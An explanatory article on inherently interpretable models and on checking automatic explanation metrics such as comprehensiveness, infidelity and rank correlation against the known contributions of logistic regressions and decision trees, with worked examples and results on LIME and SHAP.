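# Inherently interpretable model classes and the reliability of automatic explanation metrics

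## Model classes, explanations and explanation metrics

An inherently interpretable model is a machine learning model whose structure lets a person see how it reaches its outputs. For example, a credit score might add up points for a handful of factors. Most systems now in wide use, especially deep neural networks, cannot be read this way, so people use separate methods to explain particular outputs afterwards. The many available methods often disagree, so researchers grade their explanations with explanation metrics, which are scores computed without human judges. The reliability of these scores depends partly on the kind of model being explained.

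### Model classes

A model here is a function that turns an input (a patient's measurements, a sentence, an image) into an output, usually a number or the probability of a class. A model class is a family of such functions with the same form. Training selects one member of the family, called a trained model, by adjusting numerical parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. The claim that decision trees are interpretable is about a model class, but a hospital uses one particular tree, which may have anywhere from a few branches to several thousand.

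The simplest class in common use is linear regression, whose output is a weighted sum of the input features. Logistic regression uses the same sum to produce a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the class, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its absence. Each feature $x_i$ adds exactly $w_ix_i$ to the log-odds, whatever values the other features take. In a sparse linear model, most of the weights are zero.

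A decision tree sends the input through a sequence of tests, for example whether diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. An additive model keeps the sum from linear regression but replaces each straight-line term $w_ix_i$ with a curve $f_i(x_i)$, so that risk can rise with age, flatten and rise again. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, averages or adds the outputs of many trees, often hundreds.

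A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function, so a single input feature can affect the output through very many paths. Transformers are the neural networks used in current language models. They break text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer combines information from different positions using attention weights, which the network recomputes for every input.

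### Three senses of transparency

Researchers usually consider linear models and decision trees interpretable, but not deep networks. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) questioned this by distinguishing three things that people mean when they call a model transparent.

Simulatability applies to the whole model and means that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. This can refer to the size of the model or to the work needed for one prediction, and in trees the two can differ greatly. A balanced tree ten levels deep has 1,024 leaves, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but any single prediction takes only ten tests.

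A model is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, parameter and calculation means. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered features fails this test, and weights can mislead even when the features are easy to understand. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

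Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, and deep learning offers no such guarantee.

Linear models are clearly more algorithmically transparent than neural networks, but whether they are more simulatable or decomposable depends on the trained model. A compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree or a linear model with thousands of features. Linear models also tend to need hand-engineered features to match a network that works from nearly raw data, and these features make them less decomposable. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) similarly concede in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can be expected to comprehend a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is shown.

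The argument is persuasive about size, but it gives little reason to think large transformers are interpretable, since nobody can simulate them and their individual parameters have no plain meaning. Linear models also keep one advantage even when they are too large to simulate. In a logistic regression with 20,000 words as its features, the product $w_ix_i$ still gives each word's exact contribution to the log-odds.

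### Feature attribution, LIME and SHAP

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) sorts explanations into two groups. Intrinsic explanations come with the model, as with decision trees, decision lists and risk scores. Post-hoc explanations come from a separate method applied to an existing model. Some researchers, most prominently Cynthia Rudin, would use interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions.

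The most common form of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its importance to one output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this narrow task from interpretability, which is a property of the model, and from explanation in general, which also includes similar past cases and descriptions of what change would have altered the result. The attribution methods LIME and SHAP recur throughout the literature on metrics.

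LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model that need hold only near the input in question. For a document, it generates a large set of copies with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output on a copy, $z'$ records which words the copy still contains, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy differs more from the original. A cap on the number of words keeps $g$ short, and the coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the explanation put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". This matched the training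 data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put forward, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff. The Shapley value credits each player with what that player adds, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. In SHAP the features are the players:

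$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given $v$, Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions and a base value sum to the model's output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature has a larger effect. Calculating Shapley values exactly requires $2^d$ values of $v$. Kernel SHAP approximates them with a weighted regression similar to LIME's, and TreeSHAP uses the structure of tree ensembles to compute exact values much faster. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is $w_i(x_i-\mathbb{E}(x_i))$, the weight times the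 feature's difference from its average.

Both methods depend on how one defines a feature's absence. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With $(0,0)$ as the reference point, each feature receives half the credit, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. With $(1,0)$ as the reference point, the second feature receives all of it. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the same output with different reference points.

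### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example, a classifier has an added text generator trained on human-written explanations. The generator's output will resemble a good human explanation, but nothing in the set-up ties it to what the classifier did. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations carry legal consequences.

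A faithful explanation can also look foolish. Lipton describes a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs, so a classifier might learn to label anything orange a basketball. A faithful explanation of that classifier would point to the colour. An explanation that pointed to the ball's shape and seams would please most readers, but it would be false. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), by the same two authors as the definitions above, stresses that an explanation can be plausible regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation was faithful.

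Plausibility and faithfulness require different evidence. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019) assembles seven text datasets in which human annotators marked the passages that support each label. Overlap between these passages and the words a model highlights measures plausibility. It does not show that the model relied on those words, so the benchmark measures faithfulness separately, by deleting words from the input and recording how the model's prediction changes.

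### Deletion-based metrics

The idea is that if a feature mattered to an output, taking it away should change the output. The usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the intact input and record its score for the predicted class.
2. Rank the features by their attributions and select the top few.
3. Delete the selected features, or replace them with something uninformative such as a mask symbol, a zero, an average value or random pixels.
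4. Run the same model again, without retraining, and record its score for the same class.
5. Subtract the new score from the old one.

Write $s(x)$ for the score on the input $x$, $R$ for the selected features, $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input without them and $x_R$ for the input with nothing else. DeYoung and colleagues use two differences:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R})\qquad\qquad\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x_R)$$

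A good selection of words has high comprehensiveness, meaning the model loses confidence without them, and low sufficiency, meaning those words alone nearly restore the original score. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower value means a more sufficient selection.

Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, and an explanation selects the words "superb" and "acting". Without those two words the probability is 0.4, and with only those words it is 0.8. Comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. The explanation does well on both measures.

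An attribution gives every word a number, so someone has to choose how many words to select. DeYoung and colleagues either match the average length of the human-marked passages or average the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. The averaging comes from image research. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ranked the regions of an image by relevance, replaced them with random pixels from the most relevant down, and followed the score as it fell. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve:

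$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(s(x)-s(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the number of replacements. They average the result over a set of images. They replaced 100 squares of nine by nine pixels, about 16% of each image.

Unlike a single deletion, this measure gives a higher score to an explanation that ranks the words in the right order. In the film review, suppose the probability is 0.6 when only "superb" is deleted and 0.85 when only "acting" is deleted. An explanation that ranks "superb" first scores (0 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.27, while one that ranks "acting" first scores (0 + 0.05 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.18. Comprehensiveness for the pair is 0.5 in both cases.

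Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC use attributions only to select or order features. Two other metrics use the numbers themselves. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution $\phi$ as a prediction of how the score will move under a random change $I$ to the input, and penalise the squared error:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big(\big(I^{\top}\phi-(s(x)-s(x-I))\big)^2\Big)$$

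Lower infidelity is better. If the explanation of the film review gives "superb" 0.3 and "acting" 0.05, it predicts the drop from each single deletion exactly. For the double deletion, it predicts a drop of 0.35, but the actual drop is 0.5. With the three deletions equally likely, infidelity is 0.15² divided by three, or 0.0075. No pair of attributions could bring it to zero, because deleting both words causes a larger drop than the two single deletions combined, and an additive attribution cannot represent the difference.

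Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, use a correlation instead. They draw random subsets $S$ of a fixed size, set the features in each subset to baseline values, and compute

$$\text{faithfulness correlation}=\operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x_{S\to\text{baseline}})\Big)$$

Because this score is a correlation, doubling every attribution does not change it, though doing so can make the infidelity score much worse. Bhatt and colleagues warn that sampling only some of the subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. They list several possible baselines, including the mean of the training data and an input for which the model's output is close to zero.

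The choice of perturbations can largely determine which explanation scores best on infidelity. Yeh and colleagues proved that when the perturbations are random, vanishingly small and limited to one feature at a time, the explanation with the least infidelity is the model's gradient, the rate at which the output responds to each feature. When the perturbations are deletions that follow the weighting in Kernel SHAP, the explanation with the least infidelity, multiplied by the input, gives the Shapley values. The choice of metric matters too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

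Scores also need a baseline, usually a random ordering of the features. On film reviews, with a classifier that used BERT (an early transformer language model), DeYoung and colleagues measured an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for random order. Attention agreed better with the human-marked passages, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the comprehensiveness scores are right, attention was less faithful to the classifier than LIME despite this closer agreement with people.

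Deletion scores may be wrong because a review with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. A model's score on it can fall because the text is strange as well as because evidence has been removed. The classifier and the images also affect the result, even before any deletion. Samek and colleagues note that a random classifier will produce random heatmaps however good the explanation method is. In their tests of a scene classifier, gradient-based heatmaps initially beat a random ordering on images from the collection used to train the classifier, but did worse than random on images from another collection. They attribute the difference to the second collection lying outside the classifier's training data.

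### The missing comparison

Yeh and colleagues observe that when the relevant features are already known, a natural test is whether the explanation gives them high weight. They designed infidelity for cases where the relevant features are unknown. DeYoung and colleagues propose two scores but call the measurement of faithfulness an open question. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) argues that removal and perturbation tests guarantee certain desirable proxy properties, but not faithfulness to the model's exact behaviour. In the film review example, a comprehensiveness of 0.5 shows that the probability falls when two words are removed, but not how the classifier combined those words with the rest, or whether a review with missing words is a fair test.

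Anyone can compare a post-hoc explanation of a small linear model directly with the model's weights because, as Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". But such a model hardly needs a post-hoc explanation, or a metric to grade it. For the models that do need explaining, such as large transformers, the true explanation is unknown, so a metric substitutes for the comparison.

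## Logistic regression: explanations checked against known contributions

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers with known feature contributions, so researchers can use it to check both explanations and the metrics used to evaluate them.

### Scoring systems

With the smallest models of this kind, a person can do the whole calculation in their head. A scoring system is a linear classifier whose weights are small whole numbers and whose features are mostly yes-or-no questions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that screens patients for obstructive sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

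| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A patient screens positive with a total above 1. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4, so her doctor would refer her for a diagnostic test. Without hypertension she would score 0 and screen negative. Rudin and colleagues point out that calculations like this are easy when the points are 4, 4, 2, 2 and −6, and much harder when they are 53.2, 41.1, 16.3, 23.6 and −61.8.

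Finding good whole-number weights is harder than fitting an ordinary logistic regression. Rudin and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\lambda}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(\lambda,z_i)+C\cdot(\text{number of nonzero }\lambda_j),\qquad \lambda_j\in\{-10,-9,\dots,10\}$$

The loss measures the model's error on training example $z_i$, and $C$ sets the penalty for each extra feature. Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them can lose useful information. If the weights are 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and so on down to 0.05, rounding leaves 5 and 6 and discards the many small weights, which together may matter a good deal. RiskSLIM instead searches directly for whole-number weights. In 2021 it could handle thousands of examples and tens of variables within an hour. Intensive care units use the 2HELPS2B score, which RiskSLIM produced, in deciding how to treat critically ill patients.

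A text classifier with thousands of words as features has the same mathematical form, but its weights can be hard to interpret even for someone who reads them all. Suppose "Puerto" and "Rico" always appear together in the training data. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 then give identical predictions on every training document, because each pair adds up to 2. A reader who saw only the last pair might conclude that "Rico" counts against the class. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) notes more generally that when the parts of an additive model are correlated, no additive explanation is uniquely correct. The contributions are still exact for a given trained model, but another model that predicts equally well could divide them quite differently.

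### Contributions to the log-odds

Logistic regression first computes a weighted sum $s=b+\sum_m w_mx_m$ and then turns it into a probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad 1-p=\frac{e^{-s}}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Dividing the first expression by the second gives $p/(1-p)=e^{s}$, so the log-odds equal $s$, a sum with one term $w_mx_m$ for each feature. The probability is not a sum of per-feature terms, because the curve that converts $s$ into $p$ is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

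A model with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and an intercept of −1 receives the input (1, 1, 2). The features contribute 2, −1 and 1 to the log-odds, which are −1 + 2 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the probability is 0.731. The table shows the effect of setting each feature to zero in turn.

| Feature set to zero | Its contribution to the log-odds | New log-odds | New probability | Drop in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
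| $x_1$ | 2 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.462 |
| $x_2$ | −1 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.150 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |

Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the change an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. It differs between the two scales even though the explanation is exact and stays the same. On the log-odds scale, the contributions predict all three changes exactly, so infidelity is zero. On the probability scale, the errors are 2 − 0.462, −1 + 0.150 and 1 − 0.231, and the mean of their squares is about 1.23.

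A rougher explanation scores far better on the probability scale. The slope of the probability curve at this input is 0.731 × 0.269, or about 0.197. Multiplying the contributions by that slope gives 0.393, −0.197 and 0.197, with an infidelity of about 0.003. These numbers only approximate the curve with a straight line, but they are in the same units as the metric.

Deletion scores that use the probability also depend on how close it already was to 0 or 1. If the intercept were 4 instead of −1, the probability would be 0.998. Removing $x_1$ would lower it by only 0.016, though $x_1$ would still contribute 2 to the log-odds.

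### Clinical notes

In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) compared post-hoc explanations with the true contributions on real text. They trained several classifiers to predict from simulated admission notes whether an intensive care patient would die in hospital. Logistic regression did nearly as well as BigBird, a transformer built for long documents, scoring 81.1 against 83.6 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

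For one patient, they compared the features that mattered most to the logistic regression with the lists from SHAP and LIME. SHAP's list was almost the same, but it left out a token that stands for any number and included "coumadin", a blood thinner that was not on the true list. LIME's list shared only "intubated" and "unrespons" (a shortened form of "unresponsive") with the true list. A single patient is weak evidence about how often LIME fails, but this case shows that LIME can miss most of the important features of a linear model when the vocabulary is very large.

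Naylor and colleagues then scored all three explanations with automatic metrics, and the true one did not win.

| Explanation of the logistic regression | Infidelity (lower is better) | Local Lipschitz (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|
| True contributions | 0.001918 | 1.839 |
| SHAP | 0.001838 | 0.410 |
| LIME | 0.001947 | 1.076 |

The infidelity test added small random amounts to the numerical word features of 100 documents. Local Lipschitz measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The test for it replaced about a tenth of the words in each of 35 documents with words of similar meaning or use.

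Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive and suggest that researchers look for better ways to apply the metric to text. A mismatch of scale, as in the worked example, could cause it, because the true contributions are in log-odds and a metric that tracks the probability would give them a worse score. The stability result is easier to understand. When the words change, their contributions to a linear model change too, so a very stable explanation may miss some of that change.

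### LIME, SHAP and permutation importance on 20 datasets

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues proposed using the terms $w_mx_m$ as ground truth for a much larger test in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021). Rahnama and colleagues extended this work in *Can Local Additive Explanations Explain Linear Additive Models?* (2023), which covers 20 classification and 20 regression datasets, all tabular. The figures below come from the 2023 version unless otherwise noted.

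They tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with its values in other rows of the data and averages the change in the output. To avoid a mismatch of scale, they applied all three methods to the log-odds instead of the probability. They then ranked the attributions and the true contributions by absolute value and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

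On linear regression, where the output itself is the weighted sum, the average correlations were 0.885 for LIME, 0.920 for SHAP and 0.677 for permutation importance. On logistic regression, they fell to 0.258, 0.212 and 0.237. The average was negative on eight of the 20 datasets for LIME, seven for SHAP and six for permutation importance. On a travel insurance dataset, all three were negative, at −0.257, −0.172 and −0.201. Rahnama and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet trust these explanations of classifiers in high-stakes decisions.

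The experiment says little about which method is best. Each of three similarity measures puts a different method first on logistic regression:

| Similarity measure | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rank correlation | **0.258** | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.008 | 0.036 | **0.253** |
| Euclidean similarity | 0.495 | **0.503** | 0.484 |

Most of these gaps are tiny compared with the variation between datasets, where the standard deviation of the rank correlations is close to 0.4. Rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 moved SHAP from last to first on rank correlation, with 0.239 against 0.165 for LIME, but barely changed the models' accuracy. In the 2021 version, the three averages were 0.497, 0.396 and 0.550, with permutation importance highest. LIME's correlation on the Titanic passenger data was 0.779 in that version and −0.017 in the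 later one.

Rahnama and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which scores an explanation by how much the predicted probability changes when its top-ranked features are removed. On a breast cancer dataset, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance ordered the features about equally well, with correlations of 0.882, 0.871 and 0.803, but their deletion scores were 23.8, 13.7 and 73.3. A researcher who had only the deletion test would have judged permutation importance much better than the other two, although it did slightly worse in the comparison with the weights.

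### Order or size

The similarity measures disagree because Spearman's correlation uses only the order of the features, while cosine similarity depends on the relative sizes of their attributions. Cosine similarity treats each explanation as a vector and measures the angle between the two.

Suppose the true contributions are (3, 2, 1). Explanation A gives (1.02, 1.01, 1.00), and explanation B gives (2.4, 2.6, 1). A ranks the features correctly but makes them look almost equally important. B swaps the top two but gives them similar values, and it correctly shows the third as much smaller.

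| | Rank correlation with the truth | Cosine similarity to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 1 | 0.929 |
| Explanation B | 0.5 | 0.974 |

A scores higher on rank correlation, and B scores higher on cosine similarity. A would be more useful to a doctor who sees only the name of the top feature, while B would be more useful to one who wants to know whether the third feature matters much.

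Rahnama and colleagues recommend rank correlation for tabular data because users usually see a short ranked list and because the measure ignores differences in units. They acknowledge that if a dataset has many unimportant features, the order of those features is close to random, which lowers every method's score.

### Three candidates for the true explanation

A low score against $w_mx_m$ may also mean that the explanation measures a different quantity. A linear model has at least three reasonable attributions. The raw weight $w_m$ gives the change in the log-odds when the feature rises by one unit. The product $w_mx_m$ gives the change when the feature goes from zero to its actual value. If the features are independent, SHAP gives $w_m(x_m-\bar{x}_m)$, which compares the feature with its average $\bar{x}_m$.

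Take the earlier model and input again, and suppose the averages of the three features are 1, 0 and 6.

| Attribution | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Weight times value | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Weight times difference from average | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Ranking the features by weight size puts $x_1$ first and $x_3$ last. SHAP ranks $x_3$ first and $x_1$ last, because $x_1$ is exactly average for this input. The rank correlation between these two rankings is −1, and the rank correlation between the SHAP values and weight times value is −0.87. Exactly computed SHAP values can therefore score strongly negative even on a model where every number is known.

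Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, make a related point about deletion tests, which set features to zero and record the model's score. On a linear model, ranking features by the product $w_mx_m$ gives the best possible deletion order, while ranking them by the raw weights may do badly. They argue that a metric can fairly grade an explanation only if the two have compatible goals. They add that no one has shown theoretically that any replacement value is truly uninformative.

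Different baselines probably explain part of the low scores on the 20 datasets. Rahnama and colleagues converted each categorical feature, such as a person's occupation, into yes-or-no features, one for each category. For every occupation the person does not have, $x_m$ is zero and so is $w_mx_m$. SHAP assigns the same feature $-w_m\bar{x}_m$, because not being a farmer, for example, distinguishes this person from the average.

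The results fit this account well. Six of the 20 datasets have no categorical features. Averaged over those six, the rank correlations for logistic regression are 0.84 for LIME, 0.68 for SHAP and 0.71 for permutation importance. Over the other 14, they are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. Rahnama and colleagues also found that explanation accuracy falls as the number of categorical features rises. In artificial data, all three methods showed this decline for linear regression too. They suggest that the methods may also fail on classifiers because LIME and SHAP fit straight lines to probabilities, or because logistic regression has a more complex decision boundary. Neither cause fits the experiment well, since the methods were explaining the log-odds, which are exactly linear.

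But the baseline cannot explain every low correlation. The Haberman dataset of surgery patients has three features, all numerical and rescaled to have a mean of zero. If SHAP's reference point is the average of the training data, its values there should nearly equal $w_mx_m$, yet the correlation between the two was only 0.461.

Permutation importance is similarly puzzling, because it should tie with SHAP when the output is linear and signs are ignored. Replacing $x_m$ with its values from other rows changes the output by $w_m(\bar{x}_m-x_m)$ on average, which is the SHAP value with the sign reversed. The two methods do tie on two datasets for naive Bayes, whose log-odds are also a sum of one term per feature. On logistic regression for a spam dataset, though, SHAP scored 0.223 and permutation importance 0.552. The gap must come from how the researchers ran the methods, such as the number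 of samples or the choice of reference data, and not from what the methods are supposed to calculate.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that these tools are sensitive to their settings than that they misdescribe linear classifiers in general. However, *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* compared explanations from LIME, SHAP and other methods with the models' known contributions on thousands of artificial tasks and several real ones, and found that all of the methods eventually fail.

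### Suppressor variables

Even an exact explanation of a linear model can mislead people about the data. For example, suppose one microphone in a noisy room records a voice plus the hum of a machine, and a second records only the hum. The second recording contains none of the speech, but subtracting it from the first leaves only the voice. Statisticians call a feature like the second recording a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

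Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a simple version that follows earlier work by Haufe and colleagues (2014). Let the target $y$ equal a signal $z$, which is 1 or −1, and let $d$ be independent noise. The features are

$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

A linear model with weights 1 and −1 is always right, because $x_1-x_2=z$. If $z=1$ and $d=3$, the features are 4 and 3, and their contributions are 4 and −3. The second contribution is nearly as large in magnitude as the first, though the second feature alone does not help predict $y$.

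Deletion also assigns importance to the suppressor. If $d$ has a mean of zero and a variance of 9, removing $x_2$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 9, and removing $x_1$ raises it to 10. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a wider family of two-feature problems with correlated noise. LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and a simple deletion test all gave the suppressor nonzero importance. In some of these problems the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative feature, so even the top-ranked feature can be the suppressor.

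The same difficulty affects methods designed for neural networks. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), several of them reduce to the weights when the model is linear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many popular methods on artificial linear data and found that they performed poorly when suppressors were present.

Haufe and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, which measures how much the two vary together. In the example this is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, so the suppressor gets no credit. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended the idea to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, takes a local linear explanation, such as one from LIME or Kernel SHAP, and converts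 the weights in a similar way. On the XAI-TRIS benchmark, PatternLocal credited irrelevant features less often than other methods did.

Whether the weight of −1 is a mistake depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor who wants to know what causes a disease needs a different answer from an engineer who wants to know which sensor failure would break the system. Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, and by that definition $x_2$ should get zero. But the model uses $x_2$. If someone unplugged the second microphone, the hum would return, and an explanation that gave $x_2$ zero importance would not show this. The weight is faithful to the model, while the covariance is a better guide to which features carry information about the target.

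### A faithful explanation that fails the pointing game

Researchers sometimes grade explanations of image classifiers with the pointing game, which checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the object. Wang and Wang used a linear model to show that this can be a very poor test of faithfulness. They trained a sparse linear classifier on images of handwritten digits and drew boxes around the digits. The classifier was right 79.51% of the time, but with weight times pixel value as the explanation, the top pixel was inside the box for every image.

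They then changed the weights on a single pixel in the top left corner so that it made the largest contribution to the score of every digit. The change raised all ten scores by the same amount, so the model's predictions and accuracy stayed the same. The model was still sparse and linear, and the explanation was still an exact account of each score. But the pixel with the largest contribution was now always in the corner, and the pointing game result fell from 100% to 0%.

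Wang and Wang attribute the mismatch to the model, not the explanation. The explanation correctly shows that a blank corner strongly affects the scores, which a developer would want to know. The pointing game measures plausibility, since the boxes reflect where people expect the evidence to be, regardless of what the model uses.

The example depends on explaining each digit's score separately. The corner pixel adds the same amount to the scores for 1 and 7, so it doesn't affect which score is higher. An explanation of the log-odds of 7 against 1 would subtract one set of contributions from the other, and the corner pixel's contributions would cancel out.

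## Decision trees used to test explanation metrics

A decision tree is as open to inspection as a logistic regression, but it does not add up contributions from its features. The true explanation of its prediction is the list of conditions that the input met, which does not give each feature a score. Most explanation metrics need scores, or at least a ranking, so using trees to check them is harder than it looks.

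### The path as an explanation

In a binary tree, each node above the leaves compares one feature with a threshold, and the input goes left if its value is lower and right otherwise. The tests on the path to a leaf combine into one range for each feature tested. For example, if a path requires an age of at least 40 and later an age below 65, only people aged 40 to 64 can reach its leaf. Any two leaves have non-overlapping ranges for at least one feature, so each input reaches exactly one leaf.

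The path works as an explanation because its conditions guarantee the output. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, express this for a path $R$ that ends in the prediction $c$:

$$\text{for every input } x:\qquad \Big(\bigwedge_{\ell\in R}\ell(x)\Big)\;\rightarrow\; f(x)=c$$

Each $\ell$ is one condition on the path. As long as all the conditions hold, features the path does not test can take any value.

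Short paths and small trees are easiest to read, but finding the smallest tree that fits a dataset is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large cases. Most software therefore chooses one test at a time and never revisits an earlier choice, so its trees can be larger than necessary.

Izza and colleagues trained decision trees with two programs. They limited Interpretable AI's trees to six levels, while Incremental Tree Induction pruned its trees but had no depth limit. On a census dataset, Interpretable AI produced a tree with 83 nodes and 78% accuracy, and Incremental Tree Induction produced one with 509 nodes and 73% accuracy. On a letter recognition dataset, the larger tree was more accurate, with 4,857 nodes and 68% accuracy, compared with 127 nodes and 58% for the smaller one.

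### Redundant conditions

Even a short path can include conditions that make no difference to the prediction. Izza and colleagues describe a small tree that predicts whether someone will play tennis. The tree tests humidity first and predicts play if it is normal. If humidity is high, the tree tests the outlook, and predicts play under an overcast sky but not in rain or sun. On a humid, overcast day, the path includes both high humidity and an overcast sky. But the overcast sky alone determines the prediction, because the tree predicts play on every overcast day, whatever the humidity.

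A path is redundant if it would still guarantee its prediction without one of its conditions. To check this, one removes each condition in turn and tests whether the others still conflict with every path that leads to a different prediction. Here only one path ends in "no play", and it requires high humidity with rain or sun. The overcast condition conflicts with that path, so the humidity condition can be removed. The overcast condition has to stay because nothing else rules out the "no play" path.

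For some functions, every decision tree that computes the function correctly has redundant paths, so better training cannot remove the redundancy. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved this for the function that outputs 1 if at least one of $m$ binary features is 1. If the first feature tested is 1, the output is 1. If it is 0, the tree must solve the same problem for the remaining features. One path must therefore include $m-1$ features with value 0 followed by one with value 1. That path has $m$ conditions, although the last one alone guarantees the output.

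Redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues found it in an average of 32.1% of the paths in trees from Interpretable AI and 46.9% of those from Incremental Tree Induction. The redundant paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. The coverage figures give equal weight to every combination of feature values, including ones that never occur, so the share of real cases could be quite different.

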